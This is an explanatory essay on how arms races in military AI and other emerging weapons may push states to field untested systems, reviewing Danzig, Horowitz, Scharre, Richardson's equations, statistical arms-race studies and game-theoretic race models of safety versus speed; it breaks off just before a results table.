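# Arms races in AI, biotechnology and other emerging weapons, and the risk of deploying them too early

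## How competition could lead states to field weapons too early

Rival states compete in military technology as well as in numbers of soldiers and ships, and this competition can shorten the time between inventing a weapon and relying on it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology and other emerging technologies worry that a state that fears falling behind may put a new weapon into service before it knows how the weapon fails. The failures, or just uncertainty about them, may then lead governments to misread one another and respond with more weapons, including nuclear ones.

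That is a causal claim with four steps, and any of them could fail to lead to the next. An invented case with two states, A and B, shows what it would look like if all of them held:

1. Rivalry: A learns that B is building software to detect missile launches within seconds, and A's generals conclude that in a war B would always move first.
2. Early fielding: A puts its own detection software into service after trials on simulated launches only.
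3. Misjudgement: the software reports a launch that never took place, A puts its missile crews on alert, and B takes the alert for preparation to attack.
4. Armed response: B builds more nuclear missiles and keeps them ready to fire at short notice.

An arms race here means rivals building up or improving weapons in response to each other, faster than in ordinary modernisation. The defence analyst Paul Scharre disputes that the term fits military AI, but the first step requires only that states fear falling behind, which they can do without being in a race in this strict sense.

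States' fear of their rivals often comes from a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and arm in turn. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, name two conditions that make the dilemma worse: leaders believe that attack has the advantage over defence, and they cannot tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. The second condition seems to be a serious problem for military AI, because what makes a drone or a missile "AI-enabled" is its software, which satellites cannot photograph and which changes so fast that last year's estimate of a rival's abilities may already be wrong. Regan and Davidovic expect states in this position to rush weapons into service without enough testing.

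Premature deployment means putting a weapon into service before anyone has found and dealt with its main failure modes, the particular ways it can go wrong, such as mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile. The definition covers only the main ones because nobody ever finds them all. The usual safeguard is operational testing, in which the troops who will use a weapon try it under realistic conditions. Developers run their own trials earlier, but those mostly show whether the weapon meets its specification.

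### Why some failures appear only in use

The best-known account of why testing misses so much is *Technology Roulette* (2018), which Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It describes the new military technologies as complex, opaque, novel and interactive, and each property undermines testing in a different way.

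The more complex a weapon's task, the more situations testers would have to try. A weapon that must cope with twenty conditions, such as fog, jamming, decoys and nearby civilians, faces 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or just over a million, even if each condition is only present or absent. There are more if conditions vary by degree. Testers try a few combinations and generalise from them, which works tolerably well for conventional weapons. Regan and Davidovic argue that it works less well for AI because current systems are brittle, meaning that they perform well in the circumstances their makers planned for and badly in others. They add that operators may not notice when a system is outside those planned circumstances.

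Opacity means that a system may not give its users an explanation they can follow. When it gives the right answer in a test, testers cannot tell whether it did so for a reason that will continue to hold. In a fatal 2016 crash, a Tesla's Autopilot software confused the white side of a truck with the bright sky, a civilian example of an error that few people would have thought to test for.

A new technology has no record to learn from. The Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll was more powerful than its designers had estimated and exposed over 600 people to fallout. Missile warning has a similar problem. The political scientist Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there is no large dataset of nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train any warning algorithm on simulated ones.

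Interaction with an opponent is probably the hardest of the four to deal with in advance. Makers of self-driving cars can test them on public roads, among the drivers they will later meet, but a military cannot test its systems against its actual enemy beforehand. *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), a Breaking Defense article on Danzig's work, points out that the enemy's job is to do something unexpected. The enemy can also tamper with the data a system learns from. When both sides field automated systems, the systems react to each other in a combination that neither side could test in advance. Regan and Davidovic worry about attacks and counterattacks that follow one another too fast for people to intervene.

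Researchers have long disagreed about how far care can prevent such accidents. The theory of normal accidents holds that complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other will sometimes fail whatever their operators do. The theory of high reliability organisations holds that discipline, training and redundancy can keep failures very rare. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, starts from this debate and looks at how armed forces buy and develop their software. If the theory of normal accidents is right, more testing before deployment adds only a little safety, and haste adds correspondingly little risk. The claim that rivalry is dangerous because it cuts testing short therefore depends, at least in part, on the theory of high reliability organisations.

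### Danzig: superiority is not security

Danzig accepts the usual argument for seeking superior weapons, which is that they deter attack. But he argues that deterrence works by influencing an enemy's intentions, so it cannot prevent accidents such as a software fault or the escape of a pathogen.

He then argues that the pursuit of superiority makes error more likely. He expects accidents, emergent effects (unplanned behaviour that arises when parts or systems interact) and sabotage, which insecure digital systems make easier. Rivals copy new weapons soon after they appear, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety. Each advance by the leader therefore spreads the technology to more states and creates more systems that can interact badly, and an accident abroad may harm the leader's own country.

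Danzig thinks the standard reassurance, that a human will stay "in the loop" and make the final decision, is of little and declining value. A missile crew sees incoming aircraft only as radar returns that a computer has already sorted and labelled on a screen, so the crew's judgement is not an independent check on the computer. Even a leader who understands the situation may have no usable choice left. In 1914 the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia alone, and his generals told him it could not, because changing the mobilisation plan at that stage would throw the army into chaos.

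Danzig expects even a careful military to lose control of its creations "on a number of occasions", and a hurried one presumably does so more often. He also concedes that nobody can reliably estimate the risks, which weakens his argument as a basis for policy. A defence minister who cannot put even a rough number on the chance of an accident cannot weigh it against the danger of inferiority, and generals usually stress the latter danger. Danzig recommends designing systems to fail with less harm, planning for accidents, and working with opponents on shared controls, none of which requires such a number. His report also reprints a checklist from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, for use before starting a new programme. One of its questions, which reflects the security dilemma, is how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the work.

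### Horowitz: the fear of losing on speed

Danzig explains why new weapons go wrong but says less about why a state would knowingly accept the risk. Horowitz offers an explanation, which he first set out in a 2019 article called "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk he gave on it, identifies two traits of autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action): they can act faster than people, which makes them attractive, and they leave people less control over choices in battle, which is the drawback.

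The argument is that a force that can observe, decide and fire at what US officials have called "machine speed" may beat a slower one before the slower one understands what is happening. Each side therefore has a reason to remove people from the steps where they cause delay, and a stronger one if the other side already seems to be doing so. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* includes Horowitz's own caveat that fighting at machine speed can also bring a quicker defeat.

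Leaders who think they could lose a conventional war in hours may fear having no time left for a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then authorize commanders in advance to fire them, or adopt launch on warning, a posture of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before it lands. The pressure should be greatest on states that doubt their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) mainly predicts that the more a state doubts this ability, the more attractive it will find risky automation. Horowitz later named North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted. The United States, which trusts its deterrent, chose to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber.

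Such postures raise the chance of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows in a way no side intended. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. A malfunction or human error can produce an act that nobody ordered, or a state can act deliberately without knowing it has crossed its opponent's red line. Fast automated systems could lead to escalation in either way, and the state on the receiving end may not be able to tell whether anyone intended a machine's action.

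By 2026 Horowitz had hedged the argument considerably and tied the danger to timing. Early in a technology's life, users tend to expect more of it than it can do. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Later, often after accidents, they trust it less than it deserves. Their expectations match its performance only once they have experience with it. The danger is greatest when enthusiasm is high enough to get an algorithm into service but its reliability problems remain unsolved (Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation likewise single out the period just after a capability appears). Technology that matures very quickly, or so slowly that no one is tempted to field it early, would be less dangerous.

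He also gives reasons to doubt that states will behave as the argument from speed predicts. Militaries want weapons that work reliably. Leaders dislike limiting their own options in decisions about nuclear war. Faster detection could also slow a crisis down if it gives the person who has to decide more time.

### The case against waiting

Adopting weapons too late has also killed people, though most writing on this subject focuses on the danger of moving too soon. At the start of the American Civil War, breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, but leading Union generals distrusted them and stayed with muzzle-loaders. The research Horowitz cites suggests that this delay hurt the Union Army's performance. New technology had clear benefits in 1991, when precision weapons, stealth aircraft and networked command helped a US-led coalition expel Iraqi forces from Kuwait in a 100-hour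 ground war, with very low losses of its own.

A nuclear power fears that if it waits to deploy a new system, it will lose its ability to deter an attack. A state's threat to retaliate is not very credible if a first strike could destroy its leaders and communications before the leaders could order a response. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out this case for automation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, so that no attacker could hope to escape retaliation. Better warning software might also catch a real attack that existing sensors would miss. Opponents of automation answer that the same software may report an attack that is not happening. Reducing the chance of a missed attack commonly raises the chance of a false alarm, and a state that feels vulnerable will care more about the missed attack.

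Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject the idea that states must choose between safety and strength. They argue that promoters of a "purported" AI arms race with China use it to justify lower safety thresholds for military AI, which would leave the United States with systems that an adversary could exploit. Their best historical point is that American nuclear engineers developed formal risk analysis during an actual arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project veteran, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. This standard was for power stations and does not show that weapons programmes were equally strict, but it is evidence against the idea that rivalry must make states sacrifice safety.

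As a middle course, Regan and Davidovic favour fielding a weapon in stages, with only some of its functions switched on at first while testing of the others continues. A state that does this gives up less by being careful, although a rival sees only that it has fielded the weapon.

### What evidence each step would need

The full claim requires all four steps to happen in the same case, each causing the next. If each step had a 50% chance, all four would happen about one time in sixteen, so strong evidence for one step does not establish the others.

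Evidence that rivalry caused haste has to show that a state sped up a weapon because of what it believed a rival was doing. Budget records alone cannot show this, because states also rush weapons for domestic reasons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists competition among the armed services and overselling by programme managers who want funding. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun that officials and contractors had called revolutionary.

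To show that competition led a state to field a weapon too early, researchers need test records that establish which trials the military shortened, skipped or waived, what failure modes it already knew about, and whether fear of a rival was the reason. A failure in service is weak evidence by itself, since thoroughly tested weapons fail too. Cases where a state faced competitive pressure but didn't field the weapon matter just as much. The US Navy's rail gun may be one such case, because the Navy cancelled it in 2021 over problems such as rapid barrel wear.

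To establish misjudgement, researchers would have to compare what leaders believed at the time with what was true, and show that the weapon, or doubt about how it would behave, caused the difference. They can do this for older systems using archives and incident investigations. Horowitz thinks the evidence on AI in nuclear forces does not yet support even a weak empirical claim.

Showing that a state built up its weapons in response to a misjudgement requires evidence that it later decided to build or deploy more of them, and documents or officials that link this decision to the misjudgement. Timing alone is not enough, because states also replace ageing missiles on schedules they set decades earlier.

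## Whether military AI is an arms race, and what past arms races led to

Researchers have described arms races with equations since the First World War, and since the 1970s they have debated whether statistics show that arms races end in war. Nearly all of this work concerns governments building up ships, guns and troops. How far it applies to AI depends on whether states compete in AI in the same way, which Paul Scharre doubts.

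### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war mathematically while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model has two countries, A and B, whose levels of arms are x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms grow. This rate rises with the amount of arms B has, and k measures how strongly A reacts to them. It falls with the amount A already has, because arms are expensive and tiring to maintain, and a measures that burden. The constant g represents A's grievances against B, which don't depend on B's level of arms. The second equation describes B in the same way.

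In the simplest case, the two countries are identical. Both start with no arms, the burden and the grievance both equal 1, and each side reacts to the other with the same strength k. Then x and y are always equal, and the equations reduce to dx/dt = 1 − (1 − k)x. If k is less than 1, growth stops when x reaches 1/(1 − k). If k is 0.5, both sides settle at 2 units of arms. If k is 0.9, they settle at 10, so a reaction less than twice as strong leads to five times the arms. If k is 1.1, each side's reaction outweighs its burden and neither ever stops arming. With time in years, each has about 17 units after ten years and 64 after twenty. In the general case, arms settle at a fixed level if ab is greater than kl. If kl is greater and both sides have grievances, arms grow without limit.

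A race that will settle is hard to tell from one that won't when only a few years of budgets are available, as with military AI. After two years, countries with k at 0.9 have 1.8 units each, and countries with k at 1.1 have 2.2.

The model also separates hostility from fear. Suppose both countries are content, so that g and h are −1, but k is still 1.1. If each starts with fewer than 10 units, both disarm. If each starts with more than 10, they race even though neither has any aggressive intent, which is the security dilemma. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of mathematics lecture notes from Florida State University, quotes Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame as aggression is "really only defensiveness". In the model, disarmament doesn't last if grievances remain, meaning g and h are positive, because at zero arms each side begins to rearm at the rate g or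 h.

Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Together the four countries spent £199.2 million in 1909 and £289.0 million in 1913, with yearly increases of £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. In the model, if the two alliances were alike, the yearly increase should rise in a straight line with total spending, and the four points lie very close to a line. Its slope, about 0.73 a year, is an estimate of k − a, and because it is positive, the race was unstable. The line reaches zero at about £195 million, just below actual spending in 1909. Richardson took this figure to be the arms spending that goodwill between the alliances, measured by their trade, would have offset.

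Four data points are not many, and a good fit would not prove that the alliances were reacting to each other. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that budgets would grow in the same way if each country's own arms industry pushed them up, or if both countries were responding to a third. The model does not specify what x and y measure, so a researcher can also try spending, warheads or shares of national income until one fits. Surveys of this work mostly find limited evidence of stable equations. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases. Their budgets showed signs of reacting steadily to each other from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

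Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not claim that states must behave this way. The equations also do not model the decision to go to war. He thought runaway arming could lead to war, but Smith notes that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

### Do arms races end in war?

History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts how politicians have drawn opposite lessons from the two world wars. Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, blamed the arms race for the First World War, and the peacemakers of 1919 made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. The 1930s seemed to prove Grey wrong, because Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

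*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers to test whether they were more likely to become wars if both sides had been arming quickly beforehand. For each state, Wallace fitted a smooth curve to military spending and took its rate of growth. He then multiplied the two states' rates, so the result would be high only if both were arming fast. Disputes that followed an arms race nearly always became wars, and other disputes hardly ever did.

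Critics objected to both Wallace's index and the way he counted cases. Because the index multiplies the two sides' growth rates, a one-sided build-up can pass for a race. Growth of 30% on one side and 3% on the other gives the same product as growth of about 9.5% on both. Wallace also counted each pair of countries that fought in the world wars as a separate case, which turned two wars into many. One of these pairs was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was almost over.

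Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed the coding and the index, then counted the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 again. The link largely disappeared. Disputes after a mutual build-up became wars somewhat more often than others, but only three such wars remained, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. Diehl also reported that almost 77% of the wars had followed periods without an arms competition. That figure is not strong evidence against the link, because about 85% of all the disputes had also followed such periods.

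Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested Diehl's measure and another by Horn on several sets of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link in every combination, and it remained when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. She also found that many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had coded as ending without war were between countries that fought each other within five years. The table shows one of her tests using Diehl's measure beside the two earlier counts.

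| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 25% | about one in eight |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that only about a quarter of disputes after an arms race became wars. Sample studied 257 disputes, about three times as many as Diehl, so she can be more confident that disputes are more likely to become wars after an arms race than without one. If there were no link, a difference as large as hers would appear about three times in 10,000. That calculation treats every dispute as independent, which is doubtful when the same two rivals quarrel repeatedly.

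Studies that look only at disputes cannot fairly test whether arms races deter, because they miss any disputes that an arms race prevented. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) therefore identified arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 independently of disputes, then looked at what followed. They found more disputes and wars after arms races, and no sign of deterrence. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro are less negative about deterrence, but they conclude that even sharp increases in military spending bring only modest gains.

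Whether arms races cause wars is harder to establish. Two states that claim the same province will probably arm against each other, and they may well fight over it even if the arming makes no difference. The dispute would then be the cause of both the arms race and the war. Gibler and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals and by modelling the start of a dispute separately from its growth into war. But some rivalries are much more bitter than others, and the bitter ones probably produce both more weapons and more wars. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, a reply to Sample, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) called for research to determine whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious.

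The debate seems to have stalled since then. Nioutsikos, who calls it a stalemate, proposes comparing each build-up with what the two states normally spent in that period of their rivalry, then using case studies to look for their motives. Wallace's most cautious conclusion, that an arms race is at least an early warning of war, has held up better than his numbers.

These studies record budgets, disputes and wars, but not whether new weapons had been tested before states fielded them. They therefore contain no direct evidence on whether states fielded weapons too early, or on whether a weapon's failure led a government to misjudge its rival. The outcome they study is also war, whereas the fourth step of the claim needs only that a state responds with more weapons. Richardson's equations come closer to that step, since in them a state reacts to how heavily its rival is armed, but they leave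 out how well the weapons work.

### Scharre's case against the label

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that military competition in it does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He uses Wallace's definition, which is abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, caused by competition between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 20 or 25%. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, since their power is roughly comparable and each plans its defence with the other in mind, so his case rests on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal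 year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion.

Scharre is probably right that this was not an arms race in Wallace's sense, but the spending estimate is weaker evidence for that than it seems. Wallace's test concerns growth in two states' spending, and the estimate covers one state in a single year. A more basic difficulty is that AI costs little compared with ships and missiles. To raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5% to 10%, the Pentagon would have to add another $35 billion in one year, seven times what it was spending on AI research. Even if AI spending doubled three years running, to $40 billion, no single year's increase would be that large. Two states could therefore be competing as hard as they can in military software while their total budgets grow at ordinary rates. The estimate is also for 2020, so it can't be used to judge whether "arms race" is the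 right term in 2026.

Some recent writers use the term "arms race" more broadly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) says that "arms race dynamics are already observable", citing AI tools that spread after armies have tried them in battle and a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange knowledge. Scharre could accept both observations and still reject the label, because neither is about abnormal growth in spending. The disagreement is largely about the definition.

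Scharre does see a security dilemma in military AI, and he cites poison gas in the First World War as an earlier case of the harm such a dilemma can do. Germany was interested in gas partly because it feared French work on it, and gas increased the suffering on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

One danger he sees in AI is the competition in speed that Horowitz describes. Financial markets have already had a similar competition. High-speed automated trading contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices moved violently and very quickly, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on any similar safeguard among themselves.

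The other danger is that states which believe they are in a race will cut testing short. Scharre thinks militaries could manage the problems of AI reasonably well without competition, since they have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment. But they also tolerate accidents. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the service, and Scharre describes this as business as usual. A force that accepts such losses may accept an unreliable system if it believes a rival is about to field a better one. A 2019 RAND Corporation review, ordered by Congress, also found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications would be safe and perform well.

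Scharre wants officials to stop talking about an AI arms race because such talk may encourage other states to take shortcuts. He quotes Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer of weapons, who wrote in 2020 that the only thing worse than fearing AI is "fearing not having it". A Chinese planner who read that could reasonably conclude that the Americans were in a hurry, though it is not evidence that anyone skipped a test.

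Kempkey and colleagues are also cautious about whether pressure leads states to field weapons early. They call this plausible but "highly conditional", because it depends on how much speed or capability a state gives up by making a system safer, and on whether commanders at war still prefer predictable weapons. Richardson's equations leave out this trade-off between safety and speed, though later models of technology races include it.

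Scharre's most detailed example of testing cut short is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme flew only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. That condition then caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager later said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests.

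The Osprey shows that a military will sometimes skip tests it knows it needs, and that people can die as a result. But the programme was rushing to meet a deadline in Washington, and Scharre mentions no foreign rival. His examples of haste that competition may have caused are companies that hurried to bring self-driving cars and airline autopilots to market before others did. He gives no case of a state fielding a military AI system without proper testing because it feared a rival.

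## Mathematical models of racing with an unsafe technology

Unlike Richardson's equations, later models of technology races include the safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between making a technology safer and making it stronger or ready sooner. Researchers can use them to study how far a rival's presence pushes a state towards speed, and so towards early fielding. The models are of little use for studying misjudgement or armed response, because they combine everything that might go wrong after fielding into one probability of disaster.

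### How much safety a leader can afford

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model that later researchers have extended. It describes teams competing to create the first powerful AI, but it also fits two states racing for a weapon. Each state has a capability c, which represents its scientists, money and know-how, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions reduce performance, so a state's score is c − s, and the state with the higher score wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

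A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, which measures how much worse the state finds a rival's victory than its own. At e = 0 the state doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that A's capability exceeds B's by Δ, that both states know this, and that A chooses safety s. B can still win by taking fewer precautions than A, but it must also make up for its lower capability, so its own safety has to be below s − Δ. B therefore compares two payoffs:

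- If it lets A win, it gets (1 − e)s.
- If it overtakes A, it gets just under s − Δ.

Overtaking is better for B if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the most safety that A can choose without losing the race is

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

B sets its safety at s − Δ, which puts it level with A and ready to overtake. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

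With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, A's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, A's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. A can't do better than that. If it tried 0.6, for example, B could win with safety just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to B, while letting A win would be worth only half of 0.6, or 0.3.

If neither state leads, the formula gives zero safety and certain disaster, even when enmity is tiny. This result is implausible for two states that barely mind losing to each other. It follows from the assumption that the slightest edge in score decides the race.

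Firms can reduce enmity by promising to give away part of their winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the same formula to such promises. Suppose each firm pledges half the prize to causes that it values 60% as highly as keeping the money. Losing is then less bad relative to winning, and enmity of 1 works like enmity of 0.625. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 68%. States would find such a pledge harder to make, because they can't divide a military advantage the way firms divide profits.

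### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared the risk when nobody knows any team's capability, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows them all. For two teams with enmity of 1, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of zero in the first case, 33% in the second, and 42% in the third. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and two teams that learn they are close have an even stronger reason. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information usually raises the risk of disaster, although they found exceptions when enmity is low.

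Extra competitors also usually raise the risk. When enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and all information is public, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. But if each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat more rivals.

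Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same tradeoff for two states but let luck into the race. A's expected payoff is

s<sub>A</sub> × P(A wins) + (1 − e) × s<sub>B</sub> × P(B wins).

Performance k is again capability minus safety, but higher performance now only makes winning more likely. The formula for this is a logistic contest function:

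P(A wins) = exp(m k<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(m k<sub>A</sub>) + exp(m k<sub>B</sub>)]

Here m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 both sides are equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues. If two states are level and one gives up 0.1 of its safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when m is 1, to 65% when m is 6 and to 88% when m is 20. A state therefore has little reason to give up safety in a race that depends mostly on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when capabilities are unknown or private. When capabilities are public, they prove this only for the two extremes of m, and in simulations the risk dips slightly once m passes about 20.

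Public knowledge of capabilities can either reduce competition or intensify it. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the laggard sees that cutting safety won't let it win, while states that find they are close cut safety drastically. Decisiveness determines which effect is larger.

When decisiveness is very high, secrecy is dangerous mainly if both states are weak, since a state that knows it is strong expects to win even if it takes precautions. Openness is dangerous whenever the states' capabilities are close, which happens far more often. If capabilities are spread evenly over some range, both states fall in the bottom tenth 1% of the time, but their capabilities differ by less than a tenth of the range 19% of the time.

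When decisiveness is lower, public knowledge of each state's strength is safer than secrecy. Two states that know they are evenly matched gain little by dropping precautions, so they keep them. Under secrecy, a weak state still takes the risk of dropping them, and it sometimes wins by luck with an unsafe weapon.

Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, in which openness becomes the more dangerous condition once m passes 6. The difference isn't always large, though. For the same values and infinite decisiveness, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% under either condition.

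Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical example of dangerous secrecy is the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were mass-producing them, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. This is decent evidence that a state which wrongly thinks it is behind will build more weapons, but weaker evidence for the model, because the paper does not show that American engineers neglected safety in their hurry. The Air Force also held a false belief about its rival, whereas states in the model know the true odds.

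In the basic model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk, which suits a race to a single invention better than a rivalry in which both sides put weapons into service. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore try a version in which the loser's precautions matter too. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own while some of the benefit goes to the other. If enmity is 1, capabilities are unknown and both states' precautions count equally, each may choose only half as much safety as in the basic model.

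### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), illustrate the tradeoff with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Both papers rely on a later account by the philosopher Toby Ord. In the summer of 1942 a group of physicists met secretly in Berkeley, California. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that a nuclear explosion might start a reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air, which would have destroyed all complex life on Earth. He privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The physicists later found his calculations flawed and showed that such a reaction was improbable, but some kept worrying until the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion.

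The episode has most of the features of a race model. The disaster would have struck the winner along with everyone else, and enmity towards Nazi Germany was extreme. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that decisiveness also rose. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take. It made its work secret and raised spending on the project, which reached 0.4% of national income in 1944.

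The timing of the test fits the models less well. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before Trinity, so fear of a German bomb can explain the hurry of the earlier years but not the decision to go ahead in July. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a note citing Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

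Trinity is not a clear case of premature deployment either. The physicists had identified the failure mode, studied it and concluded that it was very unlikely. They were not certain, but nobody could have tested for this failure safely. The better evidence of misjudgement concerns Germany's progress. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

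### Deploying now or waiting

In the models described so far, states choose a level of safety once. In Stafford and colleagues' model they can wait, which is closer to the decision a defence ministry faces when a weapon works but nobody yet understands it well.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period it either waits or deploys a version of the technology at or below its level. A state at level 2 can deploy the level-2 version, which it barely understands, or the level-1 version, which is less likely to win but safer because the state understands it better. After each period, both states have some chance of moving up a level. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster with it. The game ends when one state deploys successfully or causes a disaster. The payoff is 0 for a win, −e for a loss and −1 for a disaster.

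A simplified case shows why a laggard might not wait. Suppose that a state at level 1 is sure to lose unless it deploys its weapon now. The weapon has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing, after which the rival wins. If e is the level of enmity, deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.5e and waiting is worth −e, so the state deploys if enmity is above 0.2. If the weapon had only a 4% chance of winning and the same 10% chance of disaster, the state would deploy only if enmity were above 0.71. In the full model, waiting is worth more because the laggard may catch up, but its decision still depends on enmity, the weapon's danger and the weapon's chance of winning.

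If the laggard catches up, it can deploy a weapon of the same power at less risk. In one case charted by Stafford and colleagues, the chance of disaster per attempt drops from 11% to 1%. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, a tied race is therefore safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back until it catches up, and a tied race is more dangerous.

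A leader facing a capable laggard may also take more risk and deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster that would hurt them both.

These results resemble Horowitz's expectation that risky automation will appeal most to states that doubt their nuclear deterrent. They also seem to imply that other countries could reduce the danger by helping a laggard catch up, but Stafford and colleagues warn against generalizing this and think that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk, whereas the effect of narrowing the gap depends on quantities that an outside government could hardly estimate.

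### Why a safer technology can raise the total risk

People sometimes drive faster on a better road, and states in this model do something similar. The effect is called risk compensation: when an action becomes less dangerous, people take it more often or in a bolder form. Stafford and colleagues give an example in which one state leads at level 2, the other is at level 1 and enmity is 0.3. A version that a state understands well carries a 5% chance of disaster each time the state deploys it. The danger of the most advanced version available to each state varies, and solving the model for three values gives these results:

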